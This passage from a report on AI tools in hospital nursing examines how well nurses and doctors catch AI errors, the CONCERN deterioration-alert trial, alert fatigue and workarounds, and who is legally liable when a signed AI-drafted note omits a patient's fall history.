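Reviewers also reject correct drafts. If they rejected 16% of the 950 correct drafts, as the vignette participants did with correct advice, they would reject about 150 while catching 25 wrong ones, so about six in seven rejections would be mistaken. Managers who looked only at those totals might conclude that staff were too suspicious and press them to accept more drafts, which would let more wrong ones through.

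### How accurate a tool would have to be

Tajima used a two-step simulation to estimate how accurate a tool must be if nurses will sometimes follow it when it is wrong.

The first step estimates reliance, the share of recommendations that a nurse follows:

Reliance = 0.471 + 0.201A − 0.20E + 0.20C + 0.10AE + 0.10AC

A is the tool's accuracy from 0 to 1, E is the nurse's years of experience divided by ten, and C is the task's complexity from 0 (low) to 1 (high). Nurses rely on the tool more when it is more accurate or the task is more complex, and less when they are more experienced.

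The second step multiplies reliance by the share of recommendations that are wrong:

Error = Reliance × (1 − A)

If a new nurse doing a complex task follows 88% of the recommendations from a tool that is 70% accurate, the predicted error rate is about 26% (88% of the 30% that are wrong). With a tool that is 90% accurate, it is about 9%. The tool must be at least 89% accurate to keep errors below 10%, and at least 78% accurate to keep them below 20%. For a nurse with ten years' experience doing a simple task, these thresholds are 81% and 54%.

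The exact figures are weak evidence, and Tajima calls them illustrative. Only the first two numbers in the reliance formula come from data, collected in three experiments in which 3,502 members of the public used software to predict the outcomes of speed dates. Tajima chose the other four numbers on theoretical grounds. Changing those four hardly affected the order of the results, so the claim that new nurses need a more accurate tool for complex tasks is better supported than any single threshold. But the formula already assumes that inexperience and complexity increase reliance.

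Another assumption is that a nurse who rejects the advice is always right. Tajima tested a version in which nurses make errors of their own. This changed little for new nurses with complex tasks, because they seldom reject the advice. But once the judgement of experienced nurses with simple tasks was right only 70% of the time, their error rate could not fall below 10% even with a perfect tool, because they would reject too much good advice.

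The main model also assumes that wrong advice is as persuasive as correct advice, but in the vignette study participants accepted 84% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. If nurses catch half of the wrong advice they would otherwise follow, the accuracy needed to keep errors below 20% falls from 78% to 52%. A hospital therefore cannot set a safe accuracy threshold until it knows how well its own reviewers detect errors.

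One calibration result is relevant even though the task was speed dating. A rise of ten percentage points in the software's accuracy increased reliance by only about two points, so people followed poor software almost as often as good software. The heart sound experiment suggests something similar, since trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 when the system went from 90% accurate to useless.

### What helped, and what did not

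Explanations did not help much. In the study by Morey and colleagues, annotations made no significant difference once participants could see a prediction, even when the highlighted data did not support it. Rayo thought the prediction, displayed as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the intensive care physicians showed that they looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they gave no extra attention to the explanations and did not go back to the chart or monitor to find out what was wrong.

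This is a problem for the American rule that exempts decision support software if a professional can review the basis for its recommendations, because professionals may not use that basis even when it is available.

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers do better when they decide before seeing the AI's advice. The intensive care physicians chose a dose before they saw the AI's, and they did well. Schlicker and colleagues tested this step separately by having half of their participants classify each heart sound before the advice appeared. Deciding first did not improve results overall, and in the last ten recordings this group scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the advice first.

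The detailed results are more encouraging than the scores because the first answers in that group stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment. Accuracy suffered when participants revised those answers. Their confidence in their own hearing fell faster than their trust in the AI, so they seem to have doubted themselves instead of the AI. Two nurses who read an insulin pen before the app displays its number could make the same mistake, so reading first protects the patient only if their reading still counts when the app disagrees.

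Experience may help a little, but the findings are mixed. In the wound experiment, participants with longer experience made more accurate judgements. Vignette participants with more than ten years' experience showed a larger gap between their trust ratings for good and bad advice, but this came from an exploratory analysis. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience. Senior intensive care physicians stopped only slightly more unsafe doses than junior ones, a difference that chance could explain.

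Asking a colleague looks more useful. The junior intensive care physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and the senior ones in 28%. If those requests count as safe responses, the juniors dealt safely with 94% of the unsafe recommendations and the seniors with 91%. But a colleague can also do harm. A researcher playing the bedside nurse tried to persuade each physician to accept one unsafe recommendation, and two juniors changed their minds and did so.

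Some errors are easier to see than others. *For the record*, a 2026 review of ambient scribes, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a much better result than the one for patient messages. Misheard words may be easier to spot because they often make nonsense of a sentence, whereas a wrong reply about a stomach bug reads well. Omissions may be harder to catch than misheard words, according to the same review. In one simulation it reports, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which is more time than many nurses could spare.

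### From a vignette to a ward

A ward nurse can check things that a participant reading a vignette cannot. The nurse can look at the patient, repeat a reading or ask a relative, and often knows what the patient was like the day before. A real patient may also come to harm, which gives the nurse more reason to take care than a ten-point score does. Nurses would probably catch some of the errors that participants missed on a screen by talking to the patient. In London, a man's false diabetes diagnosis came to light when a nurse talked to him.

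Other differences make ward work harder. Participants in these experiments could concentrate on one case at a time, without interruptions or other alarms. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, competing demands and time pressure to make oversight more difficult in practice. Even the intensive care simulation, the most realistic of the five, had no time pressure.

Errors are also likely to be much rarer on a ward than in the experiments in the table. In each experiment, between a fifth and just over half of all outputs were wrong, because researchers need enough errors to count. The nurse in the earlier example would meet a scribe's missing allergy about once every four years, and would probably be less alert when it came. Biro and colleagues suspected this effect even in their own study, where 14 of the 18 drafts were sound.

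The direct observations in Sydney avoid these problems because they involved real nurses and real doses. They support the more pessimistic interpretation, because nurses followed the policy almost every time but nearly always left out the part meant to catch errors. However, these nurses were checking people's work rather than software's. None of the five experiments observed registered nurses reviewing AI outputs for their own patients, so the miss rate that matters most to a nursing director is still unknown.

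## Do AI tools strengthen checks on working wards?

Experiments with planted errors measure how often reviewers accept a wrong answer, but they cannot establish whether daily use of a tool makes patients safer, because a ward also has colleagues, other checks and a way to call for help. A tool may strengthen those safeguards, for instance by bringing a doctor to the bedside sooner, or weaken them by producing so many alerts and corrections that nurses start to skip steps. Hospital approval and limits built into software both rely on staff continuing to use the checks as intended.

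### A score built from nurses' charting

The best evidence of improvement comes from CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses), an early warning system that researchers led by Sarah Rossetti at Columbia University built and tested. Nurses often notice that a patient looks paler or seems slightly confused before the vital signs change. They record these worries throughout the electronic record, but colleagues rarely read the entries, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, which sets out the reasoning behind the tool. Nurses could circle a value in red on a paper chart, but electronic records had nothing that stood out as clearly.

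CONCERN looks for what nurses do when they are worried about a patient. Rossetti and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, give the example of a nurse who takes vital signs every two hours when the unit's policy requires them every six. Another nurse might withhold metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is near 60 when it is usually near 90. The software also uses checks at unusual hours and, to a small extent, words of concern in nurses' notes. Every hour it analyses the past 24 hours of records, estimates the risk that the patient will deteriorate in the next 24, and gives a green, yellow or red score.

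Staff saw the colour in the patient list they already used when they logged in. Nurses, doctors and other prescribers on the unit had the same view. A double click opened a screen with the factors behind the score, its trend over up to 72 hours and a comparison with other patients. From there, staff could click through to the data behind each factor.

The trial covered 74 hospital units in two American health systems. The researchers randomly chose which units would see the score, then compared 33,024 hospital stays with CONCERN and 27,869 with usual care. The main results were:

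| Outcome | Ratio, CONCERN to usual care | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.64 | About 36% lower risk |
| Length of stay | 0.96 | About 4% shorter |
| Sepsis | 0.93 | About 7% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 1.25 | About 25% higher risk |

Older accounts give a larger effect on length of stay. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports a reduction of more than half a day, and Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025) reports one of 11.2%. The researchers corrected the paper in 2026. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of randomised trials, gives the corrected ratio of 0.96 (likely range 0.93 to 0.99), which would shorten a five-day stay by about five hours. The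 other three ratios in the table are those Patient Safety Solutions reported in 2025.

The effect on deaths matters most. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died on the units with CONCERN and 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. This is a remarkable result for a tool that shows a coloured icon in a list, and its developers also ran the trial. They had planned to compare each unit with its own results from the six months before the trial. Because many patients moved between units, they compared individual stays instead and left out the earlier data. Random assignment should make the two groups similar, but with only 74 units some imbalance could remain, and the earlier data might have revealed it.

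The finding on sepsis is weaker. The summary of the trial's 2021 protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists deaths, length of stay, cardiac arrests, intensive care transfers and readmissions as outcomes, but not sepsis. Columbia's press release also says the trial showed that CONCERN detects decline nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. Patient Safety Solutions traces that claim to an earlier study, which found a lead of "up to" 42 hours over models that used only physiological data.

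Yin and colleagues point out that a transfer to intensive care can mean either that a patient got worse or that staff recognised the danger in time, so transfers have to be read alongside deaths. In this trial, transfers rose while the risk of death fell, which suggests that staff moved some patients earlier. A hospital with no spare intensive care beds might not get the same benefit.

### Why CONCERN fits the existing checks

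The team still decides whether to examine the patient, call a senior doctor or wait, and CONCERN does not order anything or replace an observation. It can show the doctor that a nurse is watching a patient unusually closely before the vital signs cross the threshold at which an ordinary early warning score prompts a call. As long as the ward continues its normal observations, the other safeguards remain in place if a green score is wrong.

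A weakness of the design, though, is that the score depends on nurses being free to act on their worries. A nurse with too many patients may never make the extra checks that would turn a score yellow. Sensors that record vital signs automatically would also remove part of the signal, because the readings would no longer reflect a nurse's decision to take them.

Rossetti and colleagues anticipated a related problem, that nurses might chart differently once they knew software was analysing their charting. They planned to release a new version of the model every three months, but an interim check at the first site persuaded them that no update was necessary, so they used one version throughout. Over a longer period, a hospital would need to reassess CONCERN whenever it introduced a new tool that alters nurses' charting.

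### When accurate alerts are not enough

Stanford Hospital had earlier reported good results from a different kind of warning. Its software alerted a patient's nurses and physicians when a risk score passed a threshold, and they then followed an agreed procedure together. Stanford Medicine (2024) presented the alert as a way to help doctors and nurses connect. The study, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), covered four general medical units in 2021 and 2022. The researchers compared patients just above the threshold with similar patients just below it, who did not trigger an alert.

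Among patients near the threshold, who made up 963 of the 9,938 in the study, the alerts reduced escalations (emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care or cardiac arrests) by 10.4 percentage points. If 30 in every 100 of these patients would have had an escalation without the alerts, about 20 would have one with them. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 20 points. Hakimzada, a hospital doctor who reviewed the study, notes that deaths did not fall, that the study took place in one hospital and that it tested the alert and the teamwork together.

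Stanford counted fewer transfers to intensive care as a success, while CONCERN led to more transfers along with fewer deaths. A hospital that judged both tools by transfers alone would consider Stanford's a success and CONCERN a failure, despite the fewer deaths.

The Stanford result probably came more from the procedure than from how well the model predicted. Stanford used the Epic Deterioration Index, a model from a large supplier of electronic records. Edelson (2024) compared six early warning scores across 362,926 hospital stays, and the index did significantly worse than the much simpler National Early Warning Score. The best of the six was a machine learning model, so AI can predict better than the National Early Warning Score. But the tool that seemed to help at Stanford was not the most accurate available.

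Accurate alerts have also failed in practice when they did not lead to a useful response. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), the software identified patients at higher risk, since 10.4% of those with alerts died compared with 1.2% of those without. Yet notifying a nurse made no difference to deaths or transfers to intensive care. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* instead sent the warnings to a rapid response team, whose members could treat the patient. In that trial, 17.8% of patients in the alert group went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those without alerts, though the alert group left hospital about a day sooner on average. With only 571 patients, the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on transfers, but it suggests that alerting a more specialised team does not reliably prevent them.

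Yin and colleagues suggest that a good prediction may not help if staff already know that the patient is ill, nobody is clearly responsible for responding, or the warning does not change staff's decisions. Kaiser, the American health system, had better results with its own alert programme. TechTarget, a trade news publisher, reports that 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of an alert, compared with 20.4% of patients without the programme. Kaiser's researchers credited teamwork as well as the technology.

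CONCERN is therefore an exception so far. When Yin and colleagues pooled the stricter trials of predictive models on ordinary wards, the odds of death were 22% higher than with standard care, but the likely range ran from 39% lower to more than double. That range allows for real benefit or real harm. They did not pool CONCERN with these trials because it included intensive care units. CONCERN was also more than four times the combined size of the six trials in their main analysis of deaths, so their review does not contradict it, but a hospital cannot assume that another supplier's model will work as CONCERN did.

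### How staff get around a check that does not fit

Barcode scanning had a similar history before AI tools arrived. For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel and colleagues (2008) shadowed nurses, interviewed staff and analysed logs of overridden warnings to examine how nurses used scanning in five hospitals.

Researchers identified 15 ways nurses worked around barcode checks on drugs. Some nurses stuck spare copies of patients' barcodes on door frames or computer carts and scanned those. Others scanned several patients' drugs in advance and carried them round together. Nurses overrode warnings for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of drugs.

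If a nurse scans a copy of the patient's barcode on a door frame instead of the one on the patient's wrist, the hospital gets the same record, but the scan no longer proves that the nurse is with the right patient.

Koppel and colleagues also listed 31 causes, many of them mundane, such as wet or chewed wristbands, drugs without a barcode, flat batteries and unreliable wireless connections. A nurse whose scanner fails while a patient is in pain has to choose between following the procedure and treating the patient promptly. Waterproof wristbands and working batteries would have changed that, but reminding nurses of the policy would not. The study is old and does not show how often today's scanners fail, but nurses face the same choice whenever an AI tool interrupts them with something that does not seem to matter.

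### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that follows repeated alerts, especially irrelevant ones. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025. The hospital was introducing AI tools that scored patients' risk, reordered task lists and suggested text for notes. Nurses rated how likely they were to override the software in eight written scenarios, for a total score from 8 to 40.

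The average was 9.4 among nurses with low alert fatigue and 18.9 among those with high alert fatigue. Alert fatigue remained the strongest predictor after the researchers adjusted for workload, shifts and other factors. Moral distress, the strain of knowing the right thing to do but feeling unable to do it, accounted for part of the link. That part was weaker in teams where nurses felt safe to speak up. The share of nurses who expected to leave their job within a year also rose with alert fatigue, from 13% to 42%.

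Even the most fatigued nurses scored below the midpoint of the scale, so on average they leaned towards accepting the software's advice. Overriding that advice is not always a mistake. In one scenario, a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk, and a nurse who has just examined the patient may be right to dismiss the score.

Clej and colleagues concluded that nurses' responses depend less on the technology than on workload, ethical strain and the atmosphere in the team. Their data cannot support this comparison, because they had no logs of how many alerts each nurse received or how many were false, and so did not measure the technology. A ward with a poor tool would also have tired and sceptical nurses. The researchers stress that the survey recorded what nurses intended, not what they did, at one moment in one hospital, and that only 47 of the 239 had received formal training on the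 tools.

The researchers also sorted the nurses into three groups, labelled over-trusting (27%), balanced (41%) and resistant (32%). But they based the groups on measures of strain such as fatigue, sleep and distress. Nurses in the "over-trusting" group reported little strain, and their trust in the software may not be excessive.

### What American nurses report

Black Book Research, a commercial polling company, questioned 202 American nurses in August 2026. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports the answers, several of which concern the checks directly:

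| Nurses who agreed | Share |
|---|---|
| AI tools added new tasks without removing old ones | 63% |
| They write extra documentation to explain exceptions | 57% |
| They spend more time validating or correcting AI outputs | 55% |
| They changed the timing of charting or the order of care to avoid negative flags | 52% |
| They use workarounds to reduce alerts | 49% |
| They feel safe overriding AI | 38% |
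| They are less willing to report a near miss | 33% |

If these answers are typical, the tools are weakening both nurses' review of AI outputs and the reporting of near misses. Nurses who do not feel safe overriding an output are poorly placed to review it, however good their judgement. When a third of nurses become less willing to report near misses, the hospital loses warnings about mistakes that have not yet hurt anyone, including those its AI tools cause.

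The poll gives some support to the American nursing unions' argument that nurses hesitate to disagree with software. About half of the nurses (51%) reported that managers use data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching. The poll does not show that employers punish overrides, because a nurse can feel unsafe without seeing anyone disciplined.

These percentages are rough. Even with a random sample of 202 nurses, each could be off by up to seven percentage points either way. TechTarget does not describe how Black Book recruited the nurses, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Black Book also asked about AI in general, including staffing software, so a nurse who resents a rota algorithm may have given the same answers as one who distrusts a dose recommendation. The poll has no figures from before the tools arrived, when nurses already had reasons to keep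 quiet about near misses.

### Time saved and time spent checking

Suppliers usually promote AI scribes as a way to save time, and 51% of the nurses in the Black Book poll used one. A scribe saves time only if editing its draft is quicker than typing the entry. In the simulation mentioned earlier, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. As a hypothetical example, if a nurse needs 12 minutes to type a full admission assessment, editing a draft would save 7.5 minutes. If a short progress note takes four minutes to type, using the scribe would take half a minute longer. Nurses write many short entries, so a hospital could save time on admissions and lose some of it during the rest of the shift.

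The 55% who spend more time validating outputs were not asked to time themselves, and some of them may still save time overall. A hospital can find out whether the scribe saves time only by timing both the drafting and the checking of the same kind of note, before and after it introduces the scribe.

Time savings alone are also a poor measure of success, because a nurse saves the most time by signing notes without reading them. Managers who praise the wards with the fastest sign-off reward the behaviour that makes clinician review fail. Checking a sample of recordings against signed notes would expose this, but staff need paid time to do it, and that time should be counted against the time saved.

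In *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, Xie, Liu and He (2026) reviewed research on digital systems in hospitals and found no uniform effect on nurses' workload. The most credible benefits came from systems that removed duplicate entry, transferred data automatically, made information easier to find or suited the ward's routine. Complicated documentation, task switching, alerts that needed no action and verifying outputs added to workload. Nurses with good digital skills adapted better, but skill did not make up for poor design or too few staff. The review is selective and the researchers make no causal claims, but their findings agree with what the nurses in the American poll described.

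### What the useful tools had in common

CONCERN needed no new charting from nurses because it used entries they were already making. Most nurses in the Black Book poll had the opposite experience. This is probably the most practical difference between a tool that helps and one that adds work. A hospital can test for it before buying by listing every step the tool adds and every step it removes.

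The tools that seemed to help also reached nurses and doctors together. At Stanford, both had agreed beforehand how they would respond to an alert. In the two trials where alerts went only to a nurse or only to a rapid response team, transfers to intensive care did not clearly fall. With CONCERN, a nurse who disagreed with the colour shown for a patient could look up the reasons for it and discuss them with a doctor who saw the same screen. An alert is easier to ignore when one person must decide alone whether to dismiss it, and that person is left to take the blame.

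How managers use the data may matter as much as a tool's design. CONCERN works because the timing of a nurse's charting reveals concern about a patient. Half of the nurses in the poll had changed the timing of their charting or the order of care to avoid negative flags. Where that is common, a score like CONCERN's would partly measure nurses' fear of being flagged, and the hospital could lose the benefit of a good tool because of how it used another.

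None of these trials tested the features separately. Yin and colleagues also did not compare tools by how well they fit the ward's routine, so they do not conclude that fit matters more than the complexity of the prediction. They recommend that future trials measure deaths, how staff respond to alerts, how soon someone reaches the bedside and how much work the tool creates. Hospitals can collect most of this for the tools they already use. They should also track near-miss reports but interpret them carefully, because a fall in reports after a tool goes live could mean that the ward is safer or that nurses have stopped reporting.

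## Who answers for harm after sign-off?

Near-miss reports can help a hospital fix a fault before it hurts anyone. After an injury, somebody has to answer for it, and nurses who sign AI drafts want to know how much of the blame they will bear.

In a hypothetical case, a 79-year-old man comes into hospital with pneumonia. During the admission assessment he tells the nurse that he fell twice at home last month. An AI scribe drafts the assessment and leaves the falls out. The nurse, who has admitted four other patients that shift, signs the draft. The night staff see no fall risk in the record, so they leave his bed at its normal height and do not offer him help to reach the toilet. At 3 am he gets up alone, falls and breaks his hip.

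By signing, the nurse accepted responsibility for the note. That does not settle who is to blame for the broken hip, because the law offers several ways to pursue it and each depends on different facts:

| Who may answer | To whom | What someone must show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse | Professional regulator | The nurse is unfit to practise without restriction, or broke a state's rules for nurses | Warning, restrictions, or loss of registration or licence |
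| The nurse and the employer | Civil court | The nurse was careless and this caused the injury | Compensation, usually from the employer |
| The hospital itself | Civil court | It introduced or ran the tool carelessly and this caused the injury | Compensation from the hospital |
| The supplier | Civil court | The product was defective and the defect caused the injury | Compensation from the supplier |

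### The nurse before the regulator

In England, the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) could investigate the nurse, because its Code requires accurate records. A panel decides what happened, whether it amounts to misconduct or lack of competence, and whether the nurse's fitness to practise is currently impaired. A nurse who made one mistake, admitted it and now checks drafts properly may well avoid a sanction. The risk is much higher for a nurse who signed drafts for months without reading them, or who changed the note after the fall.

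In the United States, each state's board of nursing applies that state's nurse practice act, so the grounds for discipline vary. Boards can often act on unsafe practice even if no patient was harmed. The fact that software wrote the draft does not excuse an inaccurate record in either country, though workload and poor training may count in the nurse's favour.

### Negligence

To win compensation for negligence, a patient must show that the nurse owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused the injury. Under the English test from *Bolam* (1957), a nurse meets that standard if a responsible body of nurses would have accepted what the nurse did. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the accepted practice must have a logical basis. A hospital could argue that nurses everywhere skim AI drafts, but the patient could reply that skimming is illogical when AI scribes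 are known to leave things out. American courts generally compare the nurse with a reasonably careful nurse in similar circumstances, and usually require expert evidence.

In *Wilsher*, an older English case, a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, then asked a more senior doctor to check it. The senior doctor missed the mistake. In 1986 the Court of Appeal held that the junior had done enough by asking for the check, and that the senior doctor was negligent.

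If a court compared the scribe to the junior doctor, the nurse would be in the weaker position. But the junior knew he might be wrong and asked for help with a specific task, whereas a scribe gives no sign that it has dropped a remark. The nurse's position also depends on where the information came from. This nurse heard about the falls and could have added them. If the falls had appeared only in an old letter the scribe was supposed to summarise, it would be harder to call the nurse careless.

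The patient must also show that a correct note would probably have prevented the fall. Some patients fall despite a low bed and regular offers of help. If he would probably have got up alone anyway, the claim fails, however careless the note was.

In both countries, employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. NHS trusts pay such claims through a shared scheme, so English nurses seldom pay personally and have more reason to fear losing their jobs or registration. American patients can sue the nurse as well as the hospital, so some nurses buy their own insurance.

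### The hospital's own fault

A hospital can also be negligent in its own right, even if no individual nurse was. It might have introduced the scribe on a noisy ward without testing it there, or given nurses no time to read the drafts. In *Wilsher*, two judges accepted that a hospital could be directly liable if it failed to provide doctors who had enough skill and experience. In *Darling* (1965), the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld a verdict against a hospital where a young man lost his leg after staff put it in a plaster cast. One ground was that the hospital had too few trained nurses who could recognise the damage.

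Neither case involved software, but the reasoning could apply to a hospital that relies on nurses to catch an AI scribe's errors but makes it impossible for them to do so. The patient would need evidence of how the hospital ran the tool, such as the hazard log, staffing records and sample checks of drafts.

If a monthly audit shows that the scribe omits one fall history in 50 and the hospital changes nothing, the audit becomes evidence against the hospital. This might discourage managers from auditing, but English standards require hospitals to monitor their health IT systems, so the lack of an audit could also count against them.

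### The supplier

Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a patient can claim for a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. However, the Act defines products as goods or electricity, and it is unsettled whether that includes software a hospital downloads or uses online. The MHRA's guidance on which scribes are medical devices does not settle this. If the Act does not apply, the patient would have to prove that the supplier was careless in designing or testing the scribe, and the supplier would hold most of the evidence.

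American product liability is mainly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices can often meet their duty to warn by warning the clinician instead of the patient. The supplier of an AI scribe might make a similar argument if it told the hospital that nurses must check every draft. It could also blame the nurse for missing the error. California's AB 2575, which was vetoed, would have limited that second argument.

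The European Union's new *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly covers software. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while products already on the market before 9 December stay under the old directive from 1985. Some accounts give the start date as one day later because the original text did, but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrects it.

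Suppose that the man falls in a hospital in Dublin, where staff use a scribe that came on the market in 2027. He would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If his claim is plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
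- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, he need only show that a defect or its link to the injury is likely. The court then presumes it, though the supplier can try to rebut this.
- The supplier cannot escape liability because an update introduced the defect later, as long as the update was within its control.
- The nurse's failure to notice the omission does not reduce the compensation that the supplier owes him.

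The supplier may still seek a contribution from the hospital under national law, so the nurse's mistake could come up again in a second dispute. But the patient would not lose money while the supplier and the hospital argued.

The hardest question would be whether the scribe was defective. One missing fall history does not prove that the product is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The court must consider both the instructions and how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. If the supplier knew that busy nurses skim drafts, an instruction to read every word might not be enough to protect it.

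A hospital can also become liable as a manufacturer under the directive if it develops a tool for its own use. The same may apply if it substantially modifies someone else's tool outside the original maker's control and puts it into service. If a hospital builds its own scribe on a general-purpose AI model, the hospital, and not only the model's developer, may therefore have to answer for a defect.

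### The hospital's duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system (a "deployer") must assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A hospital would struggle to argue that it had met this duty if its nurses could not reject the system's output. It is less clear whether "support" includes enough time to check the output.

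This duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It is now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include triage of emergency patients. It is due to apply from 2 August 2028 to products already covered by EU safety law, which, according to National Law Review, include medical devices.

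Systems already in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public hospital could therefore use an older deterioration tool for nearly four more years before the oversight duty applies.

The duty may not cover the fall-risk case. In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) expect diagnostic tools, clinical decision support and patient triage to count as high-risk, but give document indexing and translation as examples of lower risk. A scribe that only summarises might also be lower risk, although its omissions can affect care.

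Dennstädt and colleagues also cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act. They advise hospitals to start training staff now, which makes sense despite the delay. Breaches of the high-risk duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, none of which goes to injured patients.

### What UK regulators are considering

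The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) oversees the NMC and the other bodies that regulate health professionals in the UK. In February 2026 it held a workshop on AI with 17 service users, 16 people from regulators and five others. *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (Smith, Ives and colleagues, 2026) reports the discussion. No professionals who use AI took part, because the PSA reserved separate events for them.

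One of the scenarios resembles the fall-risk case. A social worker with a high caseload uses an AI summary that wrongly describes a man called Kai as suicidal. The social worker skims it for a couple of minutes and submits it as the official record. Because of that record, other professionals arrange an unnecessary urgent mental health assessment, which distresses Kai.

The group that discussed this scenario thought existing duties were clear enough, since professionals have long had to check notes that someone else typed from their dictation. But it thought a professional under pressure might be responsible for the record without being blameworthy enough to sanction. It also suggested that guidance could help professionals insist on time to check.

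Participants were more inclined to blame the developer in a scenario where a student nurse uses an AI monitor designed for adults on a four-year-old who has fainted. The monitor classifies the child's dangerously low heart rate as normal, and neither the student nor the wider team checks the setting. One participant wanted the safeguard built into the product, with responsibility going back to the developer.

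Smith and colleagues want further work on several ideas but do not recommend them. Regulators could help professionals apply existing standards to AI instead of writing new ethical principles. Regulators could also require suitable training and discourage employers from holding frontline staff solely responsible for risks that arise elsewhere in the system.

Regulators could also specify what a careful user does. For example, professionals might have to confirm that the tool is approved for the task, follow its guidance, check that the output looks right and report any errors. This would give nurses a clearer standard, but checking that an output looks right is a poor way to find omissions. The man's assessment would have looked fine with his falls left out, and the nurse could have found the omission only by comparing the assessment with what he had said.

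### What clinicians say

Clinicians elsewhere have also called for clearer rules. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals between November 2025 and February 2026. Accountability was one of eight main themes, and participants' trust in AI depended partly on whether accountability was clearly defined. The researchers conclude that institutions need policies on how staff should use, document, challenge or override AI outputs.

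The study is small, and Jordanian law differs from English and American law. Some participants may have been talking about tools they had never used, because indirect exposure was enough to take part. But nurses in any country face the same problem if they do not know whether overriding a tool or following it carries more personal risk.

### Few decisions to go on

Smith and colleagues say there is no case law on AI tools in health and social care, including on liability. They were writing about the UK in April 2026, so this does not show whether American courts have decided such a case. The predictions above about signed AI drafts are therefore based on how courts treat other mistakes.

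The closest English decisions are about camera monitoring, and neither of the main ones concerned a signed draft. An inquest jury examined Elise Sebastian's death, but an inquest does not decide who must pay compensation. Another trust dismissed three people after a patient's death, but an employer's decision sets no precedent for the courts.

### One signer or shared blame

There is a good case for having a single person answer for each note. That person has a reason to check it, and the patient's family know whom to ask. When many people share responsibility, it can easily happen that no one takes it, as at Bristol. The dictation comparison also suggests that professionals can answer for text they did not type.

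An AI scribe differs from a typist because it selects what goes into the note, so the nurse has to notice what is missing. A clinician who dictates a letter to a typist has already chosen its contents.

The opposing argument is that the nurse who signs off becomes a "moral crumple zone", a term Smith and colleagues take from the researcher M. C. Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nurse similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the organisations that built and chose the tool. Smith and colleagues see the greatest danger where staff must use AI, lack the power to challenge it and still carry all the personal responsibility.

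Experiments on reviewers support this argument and reveal a gap in negligence law. Most of the physicians missed each error planted in the AI-drafted patient messages. If most competent professionals would miss an error, a court may decide that missing it was not negligent. The signer would then not be liable, and the patient would receive nothing unless the hospital or the supplier was at fault. Relying on one accountable signer can therefore fail patients as well as nurses.

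A patient can sue more than one defendant, so the law does not require a choice between the two sides. A sensible division would make the signer answer for what they could reasonably have checked, and the hospital and supplier for faults that only they could detect or fix. In the fall-risk case, it is fair to ask the nurse why the note omitted something the patient had said an hour earlier. But if the supplier's latest update had made the scribe drop fall histories on every ward, disciplining that nurse would not protect other patients from the same omission.

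## Designing the place of an AI tool in a chain of checks

The permissions, screens and staffing that a hospital arranges before an AI tool goes live largely determine whether a nurse or doctor has a real chance to check its output. The woman whose insulin dose should rise from 20 to 24 units is a useful example because researchers have already tested a tool that proposes this kind of change.

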